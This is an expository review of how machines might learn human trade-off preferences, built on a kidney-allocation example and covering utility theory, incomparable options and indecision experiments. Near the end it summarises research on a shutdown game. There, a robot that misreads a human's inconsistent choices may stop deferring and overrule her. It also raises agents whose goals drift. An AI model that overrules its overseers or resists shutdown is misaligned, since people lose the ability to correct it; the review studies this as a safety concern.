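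Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with a chatbot. The researchers encouraged them to treat it as a discussion partner, and gave the models no instruction except to keep their names and makers secret. These policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The remaining quarter served as a control group and talked with a chatbot about travel, because half the topics concerned chatbots and merely using one might change a person's opinion of how chatbots should behave.

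About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American political questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions, counting movement in either direction. Some of this movement is probably ordinary variation from people answering the same question twice.

The main result is that average support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant association for either set of questions, but it was only a third of the size, so its averages were less precise. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more accurate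 and enjoyable than others.

The spread of opinion, which had narrowed by 0.13 in the polls, grew after the conversations by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. This growth was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk in the polls, did not shrink after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they did not test this. They advise against training models to score well on the benchmark, since a model could produce the same shifts as a poll by quite different means.

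### Why matching averages is not enough

The results don't show that a chatbot gives people roughly the opinions they would have reached through deliberation, even for a proposal on which the average shift is identical. Suppose four people rate one proposal from 0 to 10, and each could go through both processes from the same starting point.

| Person | Before | After deliberation | After a chatbot |
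|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| **Average** | **5** | **6** | **6** |

Both processes raise average support by one point, but each person ends up with a different rating after deliberation than after the chatbot. Deliberation brings the four people's ratings closer together and the chatbot drives them further apart, as in DeliberationBench. A machine that used the chatbot ratings to estimate Ann's view after deliberation would predict firm opposition, when she would be neutral.

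The actual comparison is looser than this one. Shifts can be associated across proposals without matching in size on any of them, as long as the larger shifts tend to occur on the same proposals. The people who talked to the chatbots also had not taken part in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues found that the association held within political parties and among people with similar starting opinions. This is reassuring about groups, but the comparison is still between averages.

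Goyal and colleagues provide evidence that the individual differences are large. They ranked participants by their support for each proposal before and after deliberation, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if nobody changes place and falls as more pairs of people swap. The correlation was lower among people who had deliberated than among controls on 97% of the questions in one international poll and 93% in the other. Deliberation therefore changes the order, with some people who start out less favourable to a proposal than others finishing more favourable than them. A machine that added the average shift to each person's first answer would keep the original order and miss these changes.

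### Which answer counts as informed

Most of these studies treat the later answer as the better one, but for different reasons. The case for a deliberative poll rests on its procedure, in which a random sample of people receive a balanced briefing and hear from others who disagree with them. DeliberationBench adopts that standard. Researchers who study decision aids check whether a choice fits the patient's own values, and Nielsen and Rehbeck check whether it fits the person's own principles. Narayanan and colleagues treat neither set of answers as correct, and they warn that whoever runs a survey could choose what to display in order to get the preferences they want.

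Ruth's choice between the two patients shows how much these standards can differ. She starts by counting each dependant as 3 life years and picks patient B. With an aid designed for her decision, she would learn that the dependants are adults with other people to look after them, and would then check her choice against what she says matters to her. In a deliberative poll, she would also hear other people's arguments about what ought to matter. If one of them persuaded her that dependants should not count at all, the poll would record this as her considered opinion, although her values would have changed as well as her beliefs. In an exercise like Nielsen and Rehbeck's, she would not learn about the carers. If her choices were all consistent with a rate of 3 life years per dependant, she would have no inconsistencies to correct and would still give B the kidney. A chatbot might mention the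 carers, but perhaps only if she asked.

Anyone who wants a machine to reproduce informed preferences has to choose a method of informing people before collecting data. A machine trained on what people prefer after reading a decision aid could do badly when tested on what they prefer after a group discussion, even if it had learned the first set of preferences perfectly.

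## Writing trade-offs as a utility function

Suppose an experimenter has briefed Ruth and recorded which patient she prefers in many pairs. A machine cannot store an answer for every possible pair, so it needs a compact rule that reproduces her choices. The usual candidate is a utility function. Some preferences do not fit any utility function, and many more do not fit the simple weighted sums that researchers typically use. A machine restricted to the wrong form will make mistakes no matter how many of Ruth's answers it learns from.

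### When a utility function exists

Preferences must be complete and transitive to be written as a utility function. Completeness means that Ruth can rank any two patients, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she also ranks X at least as high as Z. If she preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no utility function could represent her preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), which is impossible.

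For a finite list of patients, these two conditions are enough, because each patient's score can be the number of patients on the list whom Ruth ranks no higher than that patient. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all changes no choice, and twice the score doesn't mean Ruth considers a patient twice as deserving.

If a feature such as life years can take any value on a continuous scale, theorists usually add a third condition, continuity. When Ruth prefers X to Y, a small enough change to either patient should not reverse her preference. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over measurable features always have a utility function.

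Absolute priorities violate continuity. A committee member might, for example, always choose the patient with more life years and consider dependants only to break a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* calls such preferences lexicographic, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary. If two patients would each gain 10 years, this member picks the one with a dependant, but any extra time for the other patient, however short, reverses the choice.

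Debreu showed that no ordinary utility function can represent these preferences. This follows from a classical result that Mandler (2020) generalises in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*. A utility function exists exactly when there is a countable list of options (one that can be numbered, even if it is endless) such that whenever the person prefers X to Y, something on the list ranks between them or level with one of them. The committee member ranks nothing between a patient with 10 years and one dependant and a patient with 10 years and none, so one of those two must be on the list. The same is true for every other possible number of years, and a continuous scale has too many values for any numbered list to cover.

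However, hospitals round their figures, which removes the problem. If life years are whole numbers and nobody has more than nine dependants, the score 10 × years + dependants exactly reproduces the absolute priority of life years over dependants. The weights depend on the rounding. If the hospital recorded half-years, an extra half-year would add only 5 points, and a patient with six more dependants would wrongly rank higher.

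### From weights to a trade-off rate

That score is a weighted sum, the simplest kind of additive utility function. An additive function scores each feature separately and adds the results. It requires independence, meaning that how Ruth trades some features against each other does not depend on the level of any feature the patients share. If she picks B over A when both have waited one year, she should still pick B when both have waited nine.

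Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that independence of this kind guarantees an additive function if at least three features matter and the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. With only two features, as in the kidney example, independence is too weak, and Ruth's trade-offs also have to add up. Suppose she makes these two judgments:

- 8 years and one dependant is at least as good as 10 years and none.
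- 10 years and two dependants is at least as good as 13 years and one.

The first dependant makes up for a drop from 10 years to 8, and the second for a drop from 13 to 10. Together they should make up for a drop from 13 to 8, so she should rank 8 years and two dependants at least as high as 13 years and none. If she doesn't, no additive function fits her preferences. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that such a condition can be needed even with three or more features, if too few of them can be adjusted finely enough to exactly offset a change in another. The number of dependants can't be adjusted that finely because it is always a whole number.

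In a linear utility function, each feature's score is a fixed weight times its amount:

u = *w*₁ × years + *w*₂ × dependants

Adding one dependant raises the score by *w*₂, and taking away *r* years lowers it by *w*₁ × *r*. The two changes cancel when *r* = *w*₂ / *w*₁, so the trade-off rate is the ratio of the weights. Weights of 1 and 3 give Ruth's initial rate of 3 life years per dependant, and so do weights of 10 and 30.

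An additive function can have more than one rate. Suppose Ruth values each year beyond the tenth at half a point and keeps everything else the same. A dependant is now worth 3 years below the tenth and 6 years above it. Patient C, with 15 years and no dependants, drops from 15 points to 12.5, while patient D, with 10 years and one dependant, stays at 13. Ruth now chooses D instead of C, whom she chose under the linear function.

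### How twenty people said they decided

To study whether people's own rules look like this, Keswani and colleagues asked 20 interviewees to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing new rules for kidney allocation. The interviewees discussed which features should count, then judged three pairs of patients and explained their reasons. The researchers built one pair for each person from features that person considered relevant. They took the other two from a study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers to those pairs.

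Almost every interviewee mentioned age without prompting, usually because a younger patient has more to gain. Twelve thought dependants were relevant, while some of the others thought counting them was unfair to people without children. Most wanted to count waiting time, but some saw it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering and some as a place in a queue. These reasons affected how they used the length of the wait. The researchers had told them that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and four interviewees gave weight to waiting time only when it fell in that range.

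Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Seven ignored small differences. In difficult cases, eight let one prominent feature decide and four gave each patient points. Two said that child dependants matter only when the children, or the patient, are young.

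When the researchers described five decision strategies, many interviewees said that assigning weights to features came closest to what they did. But they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. People's accounts of their own reasoning may also be wrong, and some interviewees confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

The table sorts rules of these kinds by the simplest function that can express them. The first row is Ruth's.

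| Rule | Linear in the original features | Additive | Any utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dependant counts as 3 life years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Having dependants counts, but their number doesn't | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dependants count only if the patient is young | No | No | Yes |
| Life years decide unless they are close, and then dependants decide | No | No | No |

The last rule comes from an interviewee who put life years first and added that dependants matter "only if the first factor is close". It sounds reasonable, but it can violate transitivity. Suppose "close" means within three years:

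- X would gain 10 years and has two dependants.
- Y would gain 12 years and has one.
- Z would gain 14 years and has none.

X beats Y and Y beats Z, because the years in each pair are close enough for dependants to settle the choice. But Z beats X, because a gap of four years is not close. No utility function can reproduce this cycle, even though there are only three patients and every number is whole. The researchers did not show anyone three patients like these. The interviewee might have revised the choices on seeing the cycle, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants usually did.

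The interviews also give reasons why someone might not want a machine to copy their rule. Three interviewees hoped an AI would be more objective than they were, since being a parent, for example, might make them overvalue dependants. A machine that learned their weights perfectly would also learn any such bias. Another interviewee liked the idea that "the computer can do the cold math" and spare them the guilt. Others feared an AI would lack empathy, and six wanted a human to make the final decision.

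### How much a weighted sum misses

Cousins and colleagues designed their kidney-allocation model around rules of thumb like these. It first converts each feature into points, using a curve or a step that it learns from one person's choices. It then adds the points and turns the difference between the two patients into a probability:

P(choose patient 1) = σ( Σᵢ [*h*ᵢ(*x*₁ᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(*x*₂ᵢ)] )

Here *x*₁ᵢ is patient 1's value on feature *i*, *h*ᵢ gives the points for that value, and σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the patients tie. If every *h*ᵢ is a straight line, the points add up to an ordinary weighted sum. The researchers derive the additive form from a version of independence for probabilities, in which the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each alone. A second version of the model lets one feature change how points are given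 for the others, which covers the rule about young patients.

The researchers simulated five decision-makers who used rules of thumb, to check that the model could recover those rules. One gave a point to the patient with more life years, to any patient with dependants and to any patient who had waited more than six years, with some random noise. The model found the thresholds at one dependant and six years. Across all five, it predicted 89% of held-out choices, compared with 85% for a weighted sum. With real participants, it averaged 90% in both kidney datasets, at most one percentage point better than the weighted sum.

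One explanation is that real people follow their rules less strictly than the simulated ones did. Another is that few of the test pairs had the combinations of features for which the two models predict different choices. The model is also limited because it scores each patient separately, so the choices it rates most likely can never form a cycle like the one with X, Y and Z.

A much larger dataset shows more of what a weighted sum misses. The Moral Machine online experiment collected about 40 million decisions on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15 million that involved two groups of pedestrians. Its starting model gave each of 20 types of character a fixed utility, added these up for each side, and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing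 illegally. This model predicted 75.6% of held-out decisions. A neural network, which could combine the same information in any way, predicted 76.8%.

To find out what the simpler model lacked, the researchers looked for dilemmas on which its predictions differed from the network's. They used the network for this because the dilemmas on which the simpler model differed most from the raw data were often flukes. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% chose to kill the humans.

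The comparison with the network was more useful. The simple model often predicted that people would let a car hit a human who was crossing illegally rather than swerve into an animal that was crossing legally, because the two penalties together outweighed the human's extra utility. Most people chose to swerve. The researchers added a feature for choices between humans and animals, and after four rounds of such additions their model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%. Looking up how people had answered each exact dilemma gave 80.4%, but that figure is inflated because the lookup table was tested on the data used to build it.

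One effect they found clearly violates independence. Suppose the choice is between a girl and an old woman, and then an adult woman joins each side. The two added women cancel out in any sum of utilities. People treated the two dilemmas alike when the girl's side was crossing legally. When it was crossing illegally, they penalised that side more if an adult was with her, perhaps because they excuse a child who breaks the rules alone. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers predicted a difference in four comparisons and no difference in eight. They found statistically significant differences in three of the four and in only one of the eight.

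Agrawal and colleagues' final model is still a weighted sum, but some of its features are combinations of the original ones. Similarly, replacing the number of dependants with a yes-or-no feature makes the second rule in the table linear. A linear function's range therefore depends on its features, and somebody has to discover which ones to add. The Moral Machine results also describe a crowd, and a pattern in the crowd's answers need not be a rule that any one person follows. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports a later use of the same method on choices between options with several features, with a model of human behaviour called Centaur in place of the network. The resulting model predicted as well as Centaur while remaining interpretable.

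### When one choice depends on the others

All of these models evaluate each case separately. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that some values cannot be applied this way. Suppose two kidneys become available, and each could go to a patient from the north of a region or a patient from the south. Ruth wants the harm of going without a kidney to fall equally on north and south, so she cannot say who should get the first kidney without knowing who gets the second.

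Her value applies to a whole decision procedure *F*, which fixes the outcome of every case. One way to score a procedure is

u(*F*) = −[(*n* − ½)² + (*s* − ½)²]

where *n* and *s* are the shares of kidneys that go north and south. An even split scores 0, and giving both kidneys to the same side scores −½.

To find what this value implies for one case, Flanigan and Si define the projection gap. Take a procedure, change its decision in that case alone, and see how much better it scores with one outcome than with the other. For case *x* and outcomes *y* and *y*′,

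Δ(*y*, *y*′; *x*) = u(*F* with *y* at *x*) − u(*F* with *y*′ at *x*)

A positive gap favours *y*. The table gives the gap for sending the first kidney north rather than south.

| Second kidney goes | Score if the first goes north | Score if the first goes south | Projection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0 | −½ | +½ |
| North | −½ | 0 | −½ |

A value is separable if it favors the same option in one case whatever happens in the others, and perfectly separable if the gap between the options is also always the same size. Total life years gained is perfectly separable, because giving a kidney to the patient who would gain four more years adds four years to the total wherever the other kidney goes. Equal sharing is the opposite, because the patient it favors depends on where the other kidney goes, and the gap is equally large either way. If somebody asks Ruth about the first kidney alone, equal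 sharing therefore gives her no reason to choose either patient.

Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons within single cases cannot identify the weight a person gives to a value whose gaps cancel in this way. Someone who holds the value and someone who doesn't will give the same pattern of answers, though one person's answers may be noisier. Suppose both northern patients are Ruth's relatives, and she puts 90% of her weight on equal sharing and 10% on favouring her family. The machine can infer only the second value from her answers, so it sends both kidneys north. If each value runs from 0 to 1, sending both north scores 0.10 by her own weights, while an even split would have scored 0.95.

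If the gaps do not quite cancel, the machine can learn a false preference. Suppose Ruth wants 60% of kidneys to go north. The first kidney's gap is now +0.70 if the second goes south and −0.30 if it goes north. If she averages the two gaps, she answers "north" for the first kidney, and likewise for the second. With 100 kidneys, the same averaging gives "north" every time. A machine that takes her answers at face value sends all 100 north instead of the 60 she wanted.

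Flanigan and Si proved these results mathematically and did not test whether people answer this way. Their proof assumes that a person gives equal weight to every possible way of deciding the other cases. Ruth might instead believe that the south usually loses out, and choose the southern patient to compensate. Her answers would then reveal something about her value, but a machine that scored patients one by one would wrongly represent that value as a fixed preference for southerners.

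Equal sharing does have a utility function, the formula for u(*F*) above, but it scores whole procedures, and no score for individual patients can replace it. The standard models, including the additive model of Cousins and colleagues, give each option a score and turn the difference into a probability. They correspond exactly to the case in which every value is perfectly separable and people are never undecided.

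A researcher could uncover Ruth's value by asking about both kidneys at once, since she would rather each side get one than the north get both. Asking about cases together quickly becomes impractical, because 20 cases with two patients each allow more than a million procedures. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state such values directly and then using those statements to interpret their choices. They leave the method to future work, which would have to address the fact that people find it hard to put their preferences into words.

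## Options that people cannot rank

With a utility function, either one patient in a pair scores higher or the two tie. But even after a thorough briefing, Ruth might have no ranking for a machine to reproduce. Suppose she knows everything she wants to know about patient A, who would gain 12 years, and patient B, who would gain 8 years and has two dependants. She doesn't think either patient should come first, nor does she think they are tied. Her preferences are then incomplete, and any single utility function will represent her as holding an opinion she does not hold.

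### A tie, a missing fact or neither

Ruth could hesitate for at least three reasons:

- She is indifferent. She ranks the patients exactly level, so any improvement to A would win her over.
- She is uncertain. Some fact she lacks, such as the age of the dependants, would settle the matter.
- The patients are incomparable for her. Neither ranks higher, they are not level, and no further fact would change this.

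Philosophers use several words for the third case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options incommensurable and reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive value relation at all. Others treat the two words as synonyms. Here "incomparable" covers all such options, whether or not some further relation holds between them.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to tell a tie from incomparability. They make one option slightly better and consider whether the person can now choose. Suppose the doctors revise A's gain from 12 years to 13. Ruth certainly prefers this A to the original. If the original A and B were tied, anything better than the original A would also be better than B, so she would now choose A. If she still cannot choose, they were not tied. Joseph Raz made the argument with a person who is torn between careers as a lawyer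 and a clarinettist, and remains torn when the legal career gets slightly better. Versions about preferences go back to the 1950s.

The argument rules out a tie, but Ruth may still be torn because she lacks a fact. The argument can also mislead if she ignores small differences, as seven of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed did. She might value each dependant at exactly 2 life years but disregard a difference of one year. If A's gain rises to 15 years and she is still torn, she probably isn't just ignoring the difference.

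### Four accounts of the gap

Raz thought that in such cases no ranking exists. Neither career is better, they are not equal, and reason permits either choice.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her main argument, applied to the kidney, starts with a version of A who would gain only one month. That version is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. A's gain is then increased one month at a time until it reaches 12 years. One extra month surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so A must still be comparable with B at 12 years. Since neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation must hold.

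Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap and yet heaps exist. If "comparable" is vague, many harmless steps can add up to a change. The objection is strong, but Chang also has a practical reason for wanting parity as a fourth relation. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) treats it as plausible that nobody can justify a choice between options that cannot be compared at all. If the options were on a par instead, the choice could be justified.

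Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that the hard cases are all borderline cases. Some colours are definitely redder than a given orange, some definitely are not, and some are borderline. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether B is better than A. One can make a vague word precise in many ways, and a claim is definitely true only if it holds under all of them. If Ruth's rate is vague between 1 and 4, each number in that range is one way of making it precise.

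Broome once relied on a principle that would rule out definite incomparability. Roughly, if A is definitely not better than B, but B might be better than A, then B is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays and is otherwise indifferent to size. By this standard, Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland because it is borderline large. The principle would make France definitely better, and therefore definitely large, even though it is only borderline large.

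Broome's remaining argument is that hard choices come in degrees. At 12 years, A is better than B for rates below 2, a third of Ruth's range. At 13 years A is better for half the range, and at 15 years for five sixths. The case for A strengthens steadily, as one would expect. If A and B were definitely incomparable throughout, it would be harder to explain why the case for A is stronger at 15 years than at 12. Broome admits that this argument is not conclusive either.

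Finally, there may be a ranking that nobody can discover. On a view of this kind, which Paul Forrester defends, Ruth's rate would have an exact value that no briefing could reveal to her. The small-improvement argument cannot refute this, because a person who doesn't know which of two options is better may well still not know after a small change to one of them.

### Several utility functions that must agree

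A machine can represent Ruth's preferences without settling this dispute. It stores a set *U* of utility functions and ranks one option above another only if they all do:

X is preferred to Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y) for every u in *U*

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness, the requirement that a person can rank every pair of options, from the theory of choice under risk. He showed that a single utility function could still respect every preference a person has. But such a function also ranks the pairs the person leaves unranked, and its numbers don't show which pairs those are. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if preferences over gambles satisfy the usual conditions except completeness, some set of utility functions reproduces both the rankings and the gaps.

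Ruth's set contains the function "life years plus *r* times dependants" for every *r* from 1 to 4. Checking *r* = 1 and *r* = 4 is enough, because the gap between two patients' scores changes linearly with *r*.

| Pair | At *r* = 1 | At *r* = 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with 12 years, or B | A leads by 2 | B leads by 4 | Unranked |
| A with 13 years, or B | A leads by 3 | B leads by 3 | Unranked |
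| A with 17 years, or B | A leads by 7 | A leads by 1 | A |
| A with 13 years, or A with 12 | 13 years leads by 1 | 13 years leads by 1 | 13 years |

The first two rows reproduce the small-improvement case. Ruth cannot rank the patients when A's gain is between 10 and 16 years. On Broome's account, every rate in the range is a way of making her preference precise. On the epistemic account, only one is her true rate. Someone who follows Raz or Chang could treat every rate in the range as one that Ruth may reasonably use.

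Two simpler methods do worse. Joshua Gert proposed giving each option a range of values and ranking one above another only if their ranges do not overlap. B's score runs from 10 to 16. If B gained 9 years instead of 8, its score would run from 11 to 17. These ranges overlap, so the rule leaves the two versions of B unranked, although the 9-year version is better at every rate. Chang also rejects Gert's model, on more general grounds.

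The other method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if some rival is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It would not rank a patient with 30 years and no dependants against a patient with one year and one dependant. Ruth can easily rank them, because the first scores 30 and the second at most 5.

Somebody still has to find the ends of the range. These are exact numbers, and Ruth may be no surer that 4 is the highest reasonable rate than she was about the right rate.

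### Choosing one's way to a loss

Critics of incomplete preferences argue that people who have them can end up worse off through a series of choices that each look reasonable. Suppose Ruth has provisionally assigned the kidney to A, who would gain 13 years. A colleague suggests B instead. Ruth cannot rank the two options, so she is free to agree, and does. Overnight A's condition worsens slightly, which cuts the gain to 12 years, and the colleague suggests switching back. Ruth cannot rank this pair either, and agrees again. The kidney is going to A again, but Ruth has exchanged a 13-year gain for a 12-year one, which is worse at every rate she considers reasonable.

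In a full money pump, she would then pay a small fee to return to her starting point, and the cycle could repeat. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has to accept every such trade to follow their preferences. Ruth's preferences allow the trades but don't require them, so the objection is weaker in her case, though one might still want a reason for her to refuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one reply, that constant switching defeats the purpose of choosing, since nobody succeeds in a career by changing it every year. This works against endless cycles, but Ruth lost a year of life by switching only twice. Another reply, based on Chang's work, is that Ruth could commit herself to B's dependants when she first chooses B, which would give her a new reason to stay with B. Broome answers that people often decide without committing themselves to anything. Wlodek Rabinowicz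 holds that Ruth may prefer either patient but may not combine her preferences into a cycle. Broome finds this explanation incomplete, because the usual argument against cycles is that they lead to losses like hers.

The switch from the 13-year A to B is an improvement only if the rate is above 2.5, and the switch from B to the 12-year A is an improvement only if the rate is below 2. No rate makes both switches improvements, so Ruth definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which switch it was. Broome counts this in favour of his own solution, vagueness. But a machine can use the same arithmetic whether or not Broome is right, by refusing any series of choices that no single rate supports. A less restrictive rule would only forbid accepting an option that is worse, at every rate, than one already turned down. That rule would also have prevented Ruth from losing a year.

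Both rules require the machine to remember earlier decisions, including those about other patients. Suppose it gives one kidney to a patient with one more dependant and 3.5 fewer life years than the rival, then gives the next to a patient with 1.5 more life years and one fewer dependant. Ruth's range permits each decision, but together they lose two years of life and gain nothing for dependants. Tossing a coin in every undecided case makes such losses routine. Over many varied cases, some fixed rate between 1 and 4 would give more life years than the coin and also favour more patients with dependants. A hospital therefore has a good reason to adopt one rate even if Ruth has none, although the machine would then be following a policy rather than reproducing her preferences.

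### Whether an optimising machine can recognise a hard choice

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents cannot identify incomparable options because their designers build them to optimise. An agent that combines its objectives into one score always finds a winner or a tie. An agent that uses Pareto optimisation keeps every option that is best in some respect, but cannot tell hard choices from easy ones or ties.

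Wang expects this to cause three problems. If human values have no exact exchange rates, giving the agent exact weights misrepresents them. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust a person who felt no difficulty in abandoning his mother to fight in a war. Finally, choices become unreliable evidence of preferences. An observer sees the same choice whether somebody who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday already preferred it, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking it over.

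The argument works against agents with a single score, but its conclusion is limited, as Wang's proposed remedy shows. The remedy is an agent with several reward models, weighted slightly differently, that treats a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. This is the same as Ruth's set of utility functions, and each member is an ordinary optimiser. An agent also does not need a single best option to act. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option at least as good as every other from choosing one that no other option beats, and an agent with a set of functions can do the second.

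*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as assistant, instead of preferences. The people affected would negotiate those norms. Wang replies that a role's norms can also produce hard choices. A transplant coordinator should save as many years of life as possible and should also treat patients fairly, and there may be no exact exchange rate between these two duties. Wang is right, but a role can include a procedure for such cases, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longest. Ruth might accept that decision even though the procedure would not show that this patient ranks higher.

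A set of functions does not solve what Wang calls the resolution problem, which is that people sometimes come to prefer one option by thinking a hard choice through, without learning any new fact. Ruth might decide that she is the sort of person who puts families first, and narrow her range to between 3 and 4. Wang holds that no current AI agent can revise its objectives in this way, and doubts that anybody should want one that could, since its goals might drift from ours. A machine meant to reproduce Ruth's preferences faces a slightly different problem, because it can represent the gap in her ranking but would have to predict how she will fill it, and she may not know that herself. Asking her is safer when there is time, but Wang points out that a self-driving car cannot hand every hard choice back to its driver.

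Wang also doubts that researchers could train a machine on people's own reports of incomparability, because most people would confuse it with indifference or uncertainty. The small-improvement test avoids part of this problem, because Ruth can be torn between B and each version of A without knowing the word "incomparable".

Safety is another argument for letting machines handle incomplete preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a game in which a robot learns what a human wants from the human's choices. It can then act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot always defers to a perfectly rational human but may not defer to one who makes mistakes. A person forced to choose between incomparable options may choose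 differently on different days, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will take this for irrationality and have less reason to defer. If Ruth has no preference between A and B, and gives the kidney to A on Monday and to B on Tuesday, such a robot could wrongly conclude that it should overrule her.

Benavoli and colleagues prove these results for an idealised game. The proofs support giving the robot a model of people that allows for gaps in their preferences, which is a weaker requirement than giving the robot gaps of its own. The term "non-Archimedean" in the title refers to their argument that an instruction to shut down should outrank any amount of success at the task, just as the committee member always put life years first.

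### What people do when they may toss a coin

Most experiments on trade-offs force people to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and let some of them choose to flip a coin instead. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. In the first study, 62 people answered 15 questions with the coin available and 60 answered the same questions without it.

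| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Without the coin | 751 | 149 | – |

When people could toss a coin instead of choosing a patient, they did so in about 30% of their answers. Language models seldom take that option when they have it, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025). If people tossed the coin because they considered the patients equal, splitting the coin answers equally between the patients should match the result from people who had to choose. The split gives the more popular patient 77%, but the people who had to choose gave that patient 83%, a statistically significant difference. Assuming the two groups were alike, the people who tossed a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced. Many of them evidently leaned one way and still preferred not to decide.

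McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to pick one, but most tossed a coin when that was allowed. The coin tosses don't show that people found the patients incomparable, since nothing favours the heavier drinker and so no values conflict. People may have thought it unfair to decide a life over one drink a week.

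In a second study, 132 people each made 40 random comparisons, with the coin available. Twenty-six never used it. For each of the other 106, the researchers tested five explanations of when that person would toss the coin, along with some general-purpose models. For 29 people, the best fit was that they tossed it when the patients' scores were too close, and for 22, when both patients were highly deserving. A neural network fitted best for 30, but it does not show why they tossed the coin. The explanation that people toss the coin unless one patient is better in every respect fitted best for nobody. This is some evidence against the crudest account of conflict, but not against a range of rates like Ruth's, which the study did not test and which can rank many pairs where each patient is better in some respect.

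People also show indecision when they aren't offered a coin toss. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews for signs such as going back and forth, hedging or calling a decision difficult. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and eight people showed signs on two or more of their three pairs. One participant, choosing between patients much like A and B, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

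### Learning from indecision

Flanigan and Si model these states with two tallies in place of one score. One tally adds up everything that favours A, weighted by how much Ruth cares about it, and the other does the same for B. If the two tallies are small in total, she is indifferent. If the total is large but the tallies are close, she is conflicted. Call the tallies *a* and *b*. Conflict then means

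|*a* − *b*| < τ(*a* + *b*)

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ruth gives 1 point for each extra year and 2 for each dependant. A's four extra years earn 4 points and B's two dependants also earn 4, so the difference is 0 and the total is 8. If two patients are identical, neither has an advantage over the other, so the difference and the total are both 0. A standard model uses only the difference and therefore treats the two pairs alike, although Ruth would agonize over only the first.

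This model is closely related to the set of utility functions. If τ is one third, Ruth is conflicted whenever A's gain is between 10 and 16 years, which is the same range in which rates from 1 to 4 disagree. With any number of features, a person is conflicted exactly when raising or lowering each weight by the fraction τ can produce functions that disagree.

To test the effect of making people choose between options they cannot rank, Flanigan and Si simulated people with 40 different sets of weights on five features. When undecided, the simulated people chose at random, went by their most important feature, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. A learning algorithm that treated these answers as real preferences misestimated the weights by 14–24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still good on average, losing at most 2.6% of the available value, but its worst single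 decision lost between 17% and 39%. Favouring similar candidates did the most damage.

They then let the simulated people report indecision. When indecision was moderate, the algorithm learned the weights to within a total error of 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions, and 0.014 after 100. With forced answers, the error after 100 questions was 0.16, even though the simulated people in that comparison answered exactly as the algorithm assumed. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. Distinguishing conflict from indifference gave almost no improvement over a plain "I can't decide". Forced answers did better only when indecision was extremely common.

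Indecision helps because it limits the possible weights from above and below. If Ruth chose B over A, that would put only a lower limit on her rate, but if she is torn between them, her central rate is probably close to 2.

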